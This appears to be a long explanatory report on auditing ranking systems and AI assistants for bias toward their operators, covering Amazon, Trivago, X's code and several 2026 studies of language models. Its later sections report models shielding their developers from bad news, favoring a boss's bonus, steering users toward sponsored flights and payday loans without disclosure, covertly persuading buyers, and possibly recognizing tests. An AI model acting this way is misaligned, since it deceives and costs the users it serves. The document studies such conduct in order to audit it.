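The tests find bias in the same direction on Amazon and Expedia but differ on its size, and they give completely conflicting results for Spotify. The Amazon figure of 42.9 places can't be literally true, because Amazon's books had an average rank of 17.5 and moving them down that far would put the typical one off the page. A fuller model by the same authors put the bias at 23.6 places.

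The controls test can mislead when the operator's products differ in ways that the data don't record. Major-label songs may have famous guests or large marketing campaigns, and a playlist editor who knows this might reasonably rank them higher. A researcher who knows only the song's tempo, the artist's past streams and a few similar facts sees unexplained favoritism. Reimers and Waldfogel use simulated data to show how severe this problem can be. The platform's own products had an average rank of 14 both when the platform was strongly biased and its products were ordinary, and when the platform was unbiased and its products had a hidden appeal. Nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the rankings and the recorded features.

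The outcome test avoids this problem because hidden appeal shows up in sales. In the simulations, it got the right answer 98 percent of the time, against 78 percent for the controls test. But the simulations assumed that a higher rank raises sales by the same proportion for every product, and the outcome test relies on that assumption. Suppose a store also favors its own products by giving them a "recommended" badge. The badge raises their sales at every rank, so they seem to deserve their places even if the store has moved them up.

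The outcome also has to measure what is good for the user. On Spotify, major-label songs got about 44 percent more streams than other songs at the same rank, which is why the outcome test suggests a bias against them. But if the extra streams came from advertising elsewhere, they don't show that listeners liked the songs more. Reimers and Waldfogel also had stream counts only for each country's 200 most popular songs and filled in low values for the rest. They inferred Amazon's sales from its sales rankings and weren't sure that the figures separated purchases from borrowing through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that includes nearly all of Amazon's own titles but only some of the others. They describe their results as an illustration of the method, not as reliable findings about the platforms.

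Haupt (2026) argues in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* that outcome tests measure the right thing when researchers can estimate what would have happened under a different ranking. Expedia made such estimates possible by shuffling the order of hotels in about 30 percent of the searches in its data, but few operators publish similar data.

### Two experts on Trivago's ranking

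In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Federal Court of Australia weighed evidence of this kind from two computer science experts, Bajanov for the ACCC and Parkes for Trivago. They had more access than most outsiders, including descriptions of the algorithm and data from three dates in four cities. For each hotel, the algorithm scored the booking sites' offers and put the highest-scoring offer in the top position. The score depended mainly on the room price and the fee the site would pay Trivago per click.

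Bajanov trained a model to predict which offer would win and measured how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Parkes changed the prices and fees in the algorithm itself and measured how often the winner changed.

| Method | Importance of price | Importance of fee |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the winner (Bajanov) | 0.7–1.0% | 52.9–59.2% |
| Changing the inputs (Parkes) | 45.5–60.0% | 33.8–44.8% |

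These results can both be right, even though they look contradictory. Suppose five booking sites offer the same room for between $200 and $202 and pay Trivago different fees. The fee will usually decide which site wins, so a model that predicts winners will give price almost no importance. But if one site raised its price to $260, it would probably lose however much it paid Trivago. Parkes compared this to apartments in his neighborhood, which all rent for about the same amount because nobody would visit an overpriced one. A model of which apartment people choose might give natural light more importance than rent, but that wouldn't mean rent doesn't matter.

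The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question, and the judge didn't choose between them. He noted that the fee was a very significant factor even by Parkes's figures. The ACCC's chair went further in *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, saying that the rankings were based "primarily" on which sites would pay the most, which matches Bajanov's result but not Parkes's.

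The price differences give a better idea of how much users lost, which neither set of percentages shows. The top offer was the cheapest in 33.2 percent of listings and cost at most 1 percent more than the cheapest in another 29.9 percent. It cost over 10 percent more in about 11 percent of listings. The ACCC's figure of 66.8 percent, the share of listings with a cheaper offer, therefore includes many trivial differences. It also counts cheaper offers that Trivago never displayed because the sites paid too little. Counting those offers is fair, since excluding them also favors Trivago, but a customer who checked every price on the page would have found fewer bad deals than the experts did.

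When the top offer wasn't the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9 percent of the time. Parkes pointed out that this almost had to be true. The algorithm relied mainly on price and fee, so an offer with a worse price usually needed a higher fee to win. The figure confirms that the fee changed choices, but it doesn't measure how large the changes were.

Trivago's best defense was that the more expensive offers were better. Parkes compared 85 top offers with the cheapest offers displayed for the same hotels and found that 87 percent of the pairs differed in features such as breakfast or free cancellation. Where the differences were statistically significant, they favored the top offer. The algorithm didn't use these features, so he inferred that booking sites bid more for clicks on better offers, and that the fee was therefore some indication of quality.

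This argument might be partly true, but a site might also bid more because it makes a larger profit on each booking. The judge rejected the inference because neither expert could see how the sites set their bids. He added that Parkes hadn't put a value on the extra features, so nobody could say whether they were worth the higher price. Parkes's comparison also left out the offers that Trivago had excluded for paying too little.

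### Estimating λ from choices

The methods so far can suggest that the operator's interest affects choices, but not how large λ is. In the three-fund example, a choice of Fund B over Fund A implies that

λ ≥ (60 − 50) / (40 − 5) ≈ 0.29

and a choice of A over B implies that λ is no more than 0.29. A single choice gives a limit in only one direction, but an auditor can narrow the range by looking at clients with different needs. Suppose the firm always earns 35 basis points more from Fund B, while the client's loss varies. The last column shows what happens if the auditor has underestimated the benefit of Fund B by 10 basis points for every client.

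| Client's loss from B | System's choice | Implied λ | Implied λ after correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | B | At least 0.29 | At least 0 |
| 14 | B | At least 0.40 | At least 0.11 |
| 21 | A | At most 0.60 | At most 0.31 |

The auditor would conclude that λ is between 0.40 and 0.60, when the choices imply a value between 0.11 and 0.31. If she had seen only the first client, correcting the error would leave no evidence against the firm. Examining thousands of clients wouldn't help, because the same error would affect every comparison.

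Ten basis points is a small error for an investment forecast. If the difference between two funds' annual returns has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an auditor would need 400 years of returns to estimate the average difference with a standard error of 10 basis points. Fees are much easier to compare because they are known in advance, so estimates of λ are most trustworthy when two products differ only in what they charge or pay.

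The bonds Egan studied come close to this ideal. A broker who sold the worse Microsoft bond cost the client 2.25 percentage points and earned 0.94 points more, which implies a λ of at least 2.4. The averages for all the matched bonds give a λ of about 1.4. Both figures assume that the broker knew about the better bond and could have sold it. If so, the broker valued a dollar of his own more than a dollar of the client's, which is putting himself first under almost any reading of the law.

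The same arithmetic gives a rough λ for Trivago. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia judge relied on estimates the parties had agreed on to set the penalty. About 57 million clicks went to top offers that weren't the cheapest. Trivago earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from such clicks than it would have from clicks on the cheapest offers. Consumers paid about A$37 million more for their rooms, or A$30 million after accounting for cancellations. Dividing the consumers' loss by Trivago's gain gives a λ of at least about 0.5.

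This estimate is probably too high, because it treats the whole difference in price as a loss. Trivago didn't have data on the room type or amenities in each offer, and some of the more expensive rooms must have been better. It also didn't know about every booking. Among the sites that reported bookings to Trivago, only about 3 percent of clicks led to one. Trivago could gain more than consumers lost because it collected a fee for every click, while consumers paid extra only when they booked.

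Reimers and Waldfogel go a step further and estimate a platform's weights from its rankings. They assume that the platform ranks products by a score of the form

κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × (1 for the platform's own products, 0 for others)

where "appeal" is an estimate of how attractive buyers would find the product regardless of its rank. For Amazon's ebooks, κ₁ was about 3.8, κ₂ about 19.3 and ψ about 12.7. Dividing ψ by κ₂ gives 0.66 units of appeal. In their model, this means that Amazon gave its own book the same rank as an equally priced rival that would sell almost twice as well in the same position.

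The bonus is measured in appeal per book and λ in appeal per dollar of Amazon's profit, so converting one to the other would require knowing how much more Amazon earns from its own books. Their definition of bias is also narrower than an operator-favoring term, because they treat the weight on price as concern for sellers, whose interests a marketplace may reasonably balance against buyers'. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more from expensive products, and ψ could be zero even if it promoted them just to collect larger commissions.

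### Different objectives, identical choices

Some choices don't help us estimate λ. Fund B is better than Fund C for both the client and the firm, so a system that prefers B to C could have a λ of 0 or 100. If the best fund for each client were always the most profitable one too, the firm could set λ as high as it liked without changing any recommendations. An outsider would see no sign of the problem until a new fund made the best fund for a client differ from the most profitable one.

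Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an objective from behavior, have studied the general version of this problem. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many objectives fit any given behavior. One of them assigns a value of zero to everything, which makes every choice equally good. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score changes neither the choices nor λ, because λ is a ratio.

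Mistakes are a more serious source of ambiguity. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish an agent's goals from its errors in pursuing them, even if we prefer the simplest explanation. For example, the robo-adviser picks Fund B if λ is 0.30, but also if λ is 0 and old sales records have led it to overvalue Fund B. Lowering λ would fix only the system that gives weight to the firm's interest, while the other needs better data.

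An outsider can sometimes tell the systems apart if the firm's earnings change. If the firm's income from Fund B fell from 40 basis points to 20, only the system with a λ of 0.30 would switch to Fund A. Firms do renegotiate such payments, so a researcher could look for a change in recommendations on the day a new contract took effect. But the fund might cut its charges to clients on the same day, which would change U as well as F.

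## Tests that change one thing and watch the output

Someone who can run the system can change a firm's payments herself, leave everything else alone, and see whether the system's choices change. An outsider who waits for the payments to change can't stop other things from changing on the same day.

### Ablation and swap tests

An *ablation test* runs the same cases with and without a suspected factor and compares the outputs. The SEC's proposal suggested this under the name of A/B testing. For the robo-adviser, an auditor would take four steps:

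1. Choose clients whose best fund isn't the firm's most profitable one.
2. Run the system normally and record the picks.
3. Enter the same earnings figure for every fund, so that the firm's interest can't favor any of them, and run the system again with the same clients, prices and menu.
4. Count the picks that changed, keeping those that had favored the firm separate from those that had gone against it.

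At a λ of 0.30, for example, the client moves from Fund B to Fund A in step 3.

A *swap test* changes only who benefits from an option, as when Funds A and B trade the amounts they pay the firm. An ablation finds only the clients who got Fund B and should have gotten Fund A, but a swap also finds clients who are slightly better off in Fund B and would be put in Fund A if it paid the firm more. If clients are evenly split between the two funds, a swap finds twice as many changes. It also keeps every input at a familiar value, which helps because a missing input may make a model behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the firm's interest.

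Step 4 matters most for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. Random changes go in both directions, so only an excess in one direction is evidence of bias. A model may also favor whichever option comes first, so the auditor should shuffle the order.

### How many cases to run

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. If a swap changes 1 percent of such a system's picks, the chance of seeing no change in n pairs of runs is 0.99ⁿ. With 300 pairs, that chance is about 5 percent, so an auditor who sees no change can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 pairs, and at a firm with a million clients, up to 1,000 people could still be affected.

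A noisy system needs far more. Let p be the share of pairs that change toward the operator and q the share that change away from it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about

n = [1.96 √(p + q) + 0.84 √(p + q − (p − q)²)]² / (p − q)²

pairs. With p at 3 percent and q at 2 percent, this comes to about 3,900. She would expect 117 changes toward the operator and 78 away. If the operator's interest had no effect, those 195 changes would split like coin flips, and a gap as large as 39 would be rare. If p were 4 percent, she would need only about 1,200 pairs.

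These figures assume that the cases are independent. Asking ten questions in 390 different wordings doesn't give an auditor 3,900 cases.

### Near-ties

Most randomly chosen cases can't reveal a small bias, because the options are too far apart for it to change the pick. At a λ of 0.05, the extra 35 basis points from Fund B add only 1.75 to its score, so a swap changes the pick only for clients whose returns from the two funds differ by less than 1.75 basis points. If these differences are spread evenly between 0 and 100 basis points, 1.75 percent of picks change, and the auditor needs about 170 clients for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If she tests only clients whose difference is 5 basis points or less, 35 percent of picks change and she needs seven clients.

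So she should include far more near-ties than would turn up by chance. She should then weight the results to match the firm's real mix of clients, because the unweighted figure of 35 percent of picks changed would badly exaggerate the problem. The clients in these near-ties also lose very little.

Near-ties offer a way around the biggest weakness in estimating λ from past choices, which is that a small error about what's good for the client can ruin the estimate. The auditor can raise Fund B's charges to the client in small steps until the system switches to Fund A, then swap the firm's earnings and look for the new switching point. This is what she would find at a λ of 0.30:

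| | Client's true loss from B at the switch | Auditor's figure if she undervalues B by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original earnings | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| Swapped earnings | −10.5 | −0.5 |
| Distance | 21 | 21 |

(A negative loss means the client does better in Fund B.) The error moves both switching points by the same amount, so it does not affect the distance between them. Twice the difference in the firm's earnings is 70, and dividing 21 by 70 gives the correct λ of 0.30.

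### Proxies and drift

A test that removes only the factor with an incriminating name can easily miss a proxy. Suppose a broker's model has one input for the revenue from each product and another for whether the product is the broker's own. In the training data, the broker's own products nearly always brought in more revenue, so the model could learn to rely on either input. Blanking out just one may change nothing because the model can still use the other, so an auditor who tests them one at a time could clear both. She has to remove them together, along with anything else that predicts revenue.

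Swapping payments also misses a preference for the house brand that a model learned from old sales records. To test for that, the auditor can swap the names instead. If she puts Fund B's name and branding on Fund A's fees and returns, and the system's recommendation follows the name, she has found a brand bias.

A clean result also goes out of date. *Just Ask for a Table* found that GPT-4o recommended a more expensive, sponsored flight 45 percent of the time, down from the roughly 71 percent it calculated from an earlier study's results. It attributes the gap to OpenAI changing the model behind the name. That's plausible, but the two tests weren't identical, and small details of a test can greatly affect the result. In one early run, the AI model that graded the answers ran out of room before giving a verdict, so the software recorded every answer as unclear. This produced a sponsored rate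 of 4.7 percent when the earlier results implied about 65 percent. An auditor should record the model version and the date, rerun the test after every update, and read some of the answers herself.

### Do assistants protect the companies that made them?

A language model has no input for the firm's earnings that researchers can change, so they have to vary who benefits in other ways. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, compared how models discuss bad news about their own developers and about other companies. They tested 21 models, three from each of seven companies, on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Their 25 prompts ranged from asking for a summary to asking whether to boycott the company. Other AI models rated how favorable each answer was on a five-point scale.

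The raw averages could mislead, because some models give everyone higher scores and some stories are worse than others. Say Company X's models average 3.0 on stories about X and 2.6 on the rest, while other companies' models average 2.7 and 2.5 on the same stories. Of the 0.4-point gap for X's models, 0.2 is because the stories about X are milder, and the remaining 0.2 is favoritism. Finke and Casper's regression makes this kind of correction for every model and story at once.

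A score of 1 would mean the best possible treatment of a model's own developer and the worst possible treatment of everyone else. The scores were 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI, all far too large to be due to chance. xAI's score is a difference of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's is about 0.14. The test found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

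An effect of 0.14 points is too small to notice in a single conversation, but some individual answers were striking. After reading that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question, Grok 4.3 advised a user to change nothing about their dealings with xAI. Two Claude models sometimes reminded users that Anthropic had made them, which no other model did.

The comparison is relative, so it can't show whether a company's own models are too lenient or its rivals' models are too harsh. It also doesn't show why the models differ. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained its models to protect it, either deliberately or by accident (for instance, by training on its employees' writing), or that a model might have developed that goal by itself. A keyword search flagged Anthropic's models as doubting that a story was genuine in 22 percent of answers about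 Anthropic, against 9 percent of answers about other companies. That could be loyalty, or the models may have had more reason to find the stories about Anthropic surprising. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial, which might reflect real progress or a better ability to recognize a test.

### Who gets the bonus

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether a model favors the person it reports to. They asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on an investment. The CEO would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, the company was on course to beat that target by $40,000. In the other half, it was on course to miss by $30,000, and cutting a $75,000 research program would save the bonus. They told the model in two sentences whether it reported to the CEO, the board or an outside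 auditor, and in every version they also told it to be objective.

Over 5,757 trials, models reporting to the CEO cut an extra 8.1 percent of the budget when the bonus was at stake. Those reporting to the board cut an extra 3.5 percent, and those reporting to the auditor 4.3 percent. The bonus made no detectable difference in placebo trials, which concerned equipment whose purchase didn't count against operating income.

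The gap between the CEO and the auditor is only 3.8 points and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance, even on a one-sided test. The swap test is more convincing. With every model reporting to the CEO, So and Imas changed only whether the bonus went to the CEO or to another executive at the same level. When the bonus was at stake, models cut an extra 12.2 percent for their own boss and an extra 4.2 percent for the other executive. Only four models were available for this test, but the gap was positive in all four.

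In a follow-up experiment, So and Imas told the models how much future value a cut would destroy, and the gap between the CEO and the auditor grew to 7.8 points. This result is weaker than it looks, because most of the gap came from models reporting to the auditor, which cut 6.9 points less when the bonus was at stake. Models reporting to the CEO cut only 0.9 points more. The gap also falls to 4.2 points when a DeepSeek model that So and Imas excluded for its anomalous results is included.

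Five of the eight models clearly responded to the CEO's bonus, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. So and Imas chose some of the eight because they expected those models to respond, so we can't infer from this share how common the behavior is among all models. An instruction that named the bonus as a conflict and told the models to ignore it cut the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to identify conflicts reduced the effect much less.

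### Reversing a private target

Some assistants consist of several models that pass messages to each other, so the one that talks to the user may never see the operator's instructions. Li (2026) ran a swap test on such a system in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*. The test used 25 fictional choices between two options, such as two language courses, each better in one way that mattered to the user. Li privately instructed the system to push one option, then reversed the instruction. A model that always recommended the same option would match the instruction half the time, so its net score would be zero.

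Li ran every choice five times for each target, in two setups. In the direct setup, the model answering the user received the private instruction itself. In the chain, it received only a version that other steps had rewritten. Both setups used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, and each produced 250 replies.

| Reply | Direct | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the target | 14.8% | 26.0% |
| Recommended the other option | 30.4% | 6.4% |
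| Made no overall choice | 54.8% | 67.6% |
| Target minus other option | −15.6 points | +19.6 points |

An auditor who tested only the final model, with the instruction in plain view, would have found that it leaned against the operator's target, even though the complete chain leaned toward it. The gap was 35.2 points (95 percent interval about 26 to 45), and the complete chain favored the target more than the final model did for 22 of the 25 choices. An auditor therefore has to test the whole system that users interact with.

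She also has to count the replies that make no choice, because leaving them out can exaggerate the effect. The chain picked the target in 80 percent of the replies that chose an option, but in only 26 percent of all replies. Li tested one model on artificial choices, and whoever classified the replies may have known which option was the target. The two setups also differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference produced the gap between their results.

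### Telling a model to favor a sponsor

The sponsorship studies are the closest to the commercial problem. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant and suggested, but did not require, that they prioritize certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. The study drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

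Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of customers who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

According to *Just Ask for a Table*, the sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500, far more than the others at $500 to $700. At the middle of those ranges, a traveler who buys the sponsored flight loses $750. If the operator earned a 20 percent commission, the highest rate that Wu and colleagues tried, it would gain $270. A model that makes that trade is acting as if λ were at least 2.8.

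In a second experiment, the user asked to book a specific flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of those replies. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a check for factual accuracy would have passed nearly all of these replies.

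The results were worse for a harmful product. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the sponsors were payday lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor 71 percent of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). The OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

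In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. They had 2,012 people choose an ebook to keep, using either a search page or one of five recent models. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

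| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect on how often people chose them, but persuasion nearly tripled the rate. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, which counts against disclosure as a remedy. However, the stakes were low, and most participants would have preferred a dollar to the book they chose.

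Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot noticed any bias. An auditor with the list of sponsored books could have detected it in ten conversations by counting how many people chose one. The chance that five or more would do so is about 3 percent if the chatbot is neutral and about 85 percent at the rate in the experiment.

A biased assistant can also influence the choice before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that asks the customer a question and then picks a product. After a neutral question, it picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases, the same 16 in which that product was best. After a question chosen to help the sponsor, it picked the sponsored product in 28 cases, and all 12 additional picks were worse for the customer. For example, suppose the sponsored laptop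 is light but has a weak battery. The assistant asks whether weight matters, never mentions batteries, and then honestly picks the best laptop for someone who cares about weight. Testing only that last step would reveal nothing wrong, so an auditor has to rerun the conversation from the start.

### Obedience or a hidden objective?

In the sponsorship studies, researchers told models to promote certain products, and most of the models did. These experiments show what a model does when its operator adds such an instruction. They don't show that the model has a hidden objective, or that any particular company has added such an instruction.

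But the traveler overpays by $750 whether the preference came from training or from a sentence in the instructions, so its source matters mainly for choosing a remedy.

Obedience doesn't explain all of the results either. When Wu and colleagues also told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it less often whichever side the researchers told it to favor. The models also responded less consistently to the size of the commission than to the cost to the customer. A system trying to maximize the operator's revenue should recommend the sponsored flight more often for a 20 percent commission than for 1 percent. Most of these models seem to have reacted to the mention of a sponsor without weighing the size of the commission, although some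 already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate had little room to rise.

The objection doesn't apply to the studies of developers and bosses. Finke and Casper's prompts didn't ask models to protect anyone, and So and Imas explicitly asked for objectivity. The effects in these studies look smaller than the sponsorship effects, though the scales aren't comparable.

An auditor with enough access can separate the two explanations with an ablation, running the assistant with and without the operator's written instructions. The difference in output shows what the instructions contribute. Any favoritism that remains without them must come from somewhere else, such as the training or the list of products.

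### Ads in chatbots, and the promise about answers

OpenAI now shows ads in ChatGPT in 89 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The ads appear on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

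The system that selects ChatGPT's ads is separate from the one that writes its answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidates. It also runs auctions, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

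Ad formats are changing quickly. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed in October that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents," in which clicking an ad opens a conversation with a business-sponsored assistant. Users may find it harder to separate that conversation from ChatGPT's own advice than to ignore an ad in a box.

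*Just Ask for a Table* reports that Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI promises to keep advertisers from influencing its answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," and adds that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you," as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

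None of the sponsorship studies above tests this promise, because the researchers supplied the sponsors' instructions themselves. The separate ad system is some reassurance, but the description of it comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators should require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the model.

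Outsiders could already run part of such an audit. An advertiser could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to run its campaign that day, ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every day, and count how often the answers recommend its product. If the campaign raised the rate from 10 percent to 11 percent, the advertiser would need about 14,700 answers from days with the campaign and another 14,700 from days without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Researchers could also compare Free accounts that have ads with Free accounts that have turned them off. That would be better than comparing free users with paying ones, who may get a different model.

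Neither test would detect a slower kind of influence. A chatbot that carries ads can show more of them in longer conversations. If a company trained its model to prolong conversations, its ad revenue would probably rise, but the answers would change for everyone, including people who never see an ad. Comparing accounts with and without ads would then show no difference. To find out whether the model was trained to use conversation length as a proxy for ad revenue, an auditor would need to know what the company rewarded in training.

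## Reading the code, the data and the model

A company's code and records show what it rewarded in training and can reveal terms that a tester would miss. With the original three funds, a λ of 0.25 changes none of the robo-adviser's picks, but anyone who reads the formula can see it. Rules that rarely apply are also hard to find from outside. Suppose a single line of code favors Fund B only in accounts of more than $5 million, which make up one in 10,000. Someone reading the code could find that line, but a tester who picks clients at random would have to try about 30,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of including even one such account.

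Reading works best on the parts of a system that people wrote. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, and interpreting them is very different from reading something a person wrote.

### Reviewing a written formula

A reviewer starts at the final score and works backward. For each input, she finds out where the number comes from and who gains when it goes up. She also checks the fixed settings, the filters that remove options before the scoring starts, and any adjustments made after it. In the robo-adviser's program, she might find these lines:

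| Part of the program | Line | What she would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Drop funds with a partner tier below 2 | Does the firm set the tiers by how much each fund company pays it? |
| Preset | Keep 8 percent in cash at the affiliated bank | Who chose 8 percent, and what would clients earn if it were 4? |
| Score | Expected return − charges + 0.3 × margin | Whose margin is it? |
| Tie-break | Prefer the fund with the lower product number | Do the firm's own funds have low numbers? |
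| Input | Take expected return from model file 12 | What data did the firm train the model on? |

A search for the word "revenue" would find none of these. The review would also have found Schwab's preset share of cash and Robinhood's short list of wholesalers, but it wouldn't have shown how much they cost customers. The reviewer needs the kind of analysis both firms had done internally to measure that cost.

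She also has to check that she is reading the program the firm uses. One way is to run 1,000 recorded cases through her copy and see whether its picks match the recorded ones. The last line of the table is a bigger problem, because the answer isn't in the code.

### What X's published code shows

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The first release came on March 31, 2023. For each post, Twitter's models predicted how likely a person was to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and ranked posts by the sum. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this formula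 the most important thing Twitter revealed. The formula wasn't in the code, because Twitter adjusted the weights too often to keep them there and had to publish them separately.

The code did contain a term that favored the operator. As Messing (2023) explained in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, it doubled the scores of paying subscribers' posts for readers who didn't follow the author and quadrupled them for readers who did. With its score quadrupled, a subscriber's post would outrank a non-subscriber's post with three times its predicted engagement. Twitter collected fees from the authors it moved up in readers' feeds. Narayanan cautioned that a score four times as high doesn't mean four times as many views, because readers' reactions feed back into the ranking. Only Twitter could measure the effect on reach, by testing the feed with and without the multiplier.

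The code also labeled posts by Democrats, Republicans, "power users" and Elon Musk, who owned the company. Musk's label was "author_is_elon." A Twitter engineering manager said it was "only for stats tracking purposes," and Musk said he hadn't known about it (Capelouto, 2023, *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm*). People had reason to be suspicious, because the newsletter Platformer had reported that February that Musk ordered engineers to build a system to promote his posts. Twitter soon deleted the tracking code.

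Twitter's explanation may well be true, but tracking can still do harm. Messing found that the code sent the statistics on Musk to Twitter's experiment platform, which the company had used, at least in the past, to decide which changes to launch. Suppose engineers test ten changes that are equally good for readers, but five raise the owner's reach and five lower it. If they launch only the five that raise it, the feed will favor him even though the ranking formula never mentions him. Nothing in the code shows that this happened. To find out, a reviewer would need the records of what Twitter launched and why.

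Some readers misread the code. Messing found that the code behind reports of Twitter demoting posts about Ukraine belonged to its live audio product. Other readers mistook search settings for main feed settings.

X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, and Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A model based on Grok, the language model behind X's chatbot, now made the predictions. In notes reproduced by HackerNoon, X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics." That removed many places where somebody could have written in a preference, but it also left reviewers less code to read. X withheld the training data and, "for security reasons," the weights. One researcher told Engadget that outsiders had the code but not the model they needed to run the algorithm. In May, X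 (2026) added a version that people could run from end to end.

A much fuller release followed on August 13. X said it wanted people to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair," as quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The release included the weights in use, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The table applies some of these weights to an imaginary post.

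| What the reader might do | X's weight | Probability for this post | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like it | 0.5 | 4% | +0.020 |
| Reply to it | 5 | 0.5% | +0.025 |
| Copy its link to share | 20 | 0.1% | +0.020 |
| Follow a link to another site | 0.2 | 2% | +0.004 |
| Report it | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 |

The weights apply to predicted probabilities. A report's negative weight is 468 times the size of a like's positive weight, but a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. So on average, the risk of a report takes away less than half of what the chance of a like adds. X added a correction explaining this the next day, after some people had concluded from the weights that one report cancels out 468 likes.

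None of these weights is explicitly tied to X's revenue. But people who find the feed engaging stay longer and see more ads, as Messing points out, so any of the positive weights could serve X as well as the reader. The weight on following a link to another site is the most important one for a reviewer to ask about, because a reader who leaves stops seeing X's ads. It is a twenty-fifth of the weight on replying. There may be an innocent explanation, since a click is weak evidence that the article was any good, and X gives even less weight (0.05) to opening a photo or video, which keeps the reader on X. The code can't show why X chose the number, but records of the decision might.

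The release also leaves out how X uses some of its controls. One label, FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The code shows what the label does but not whose posts have received it. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) reports that X is testing a tool that gives some users monthly totals of the labels on their account and posts, without matching labels to individual posts. It adds that X still withheld some details to prevent manipulation and hadn't published its advertising systems. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, X's head of product described the release more narrowly, as the core code that retrieves and ranks posts for a given user.

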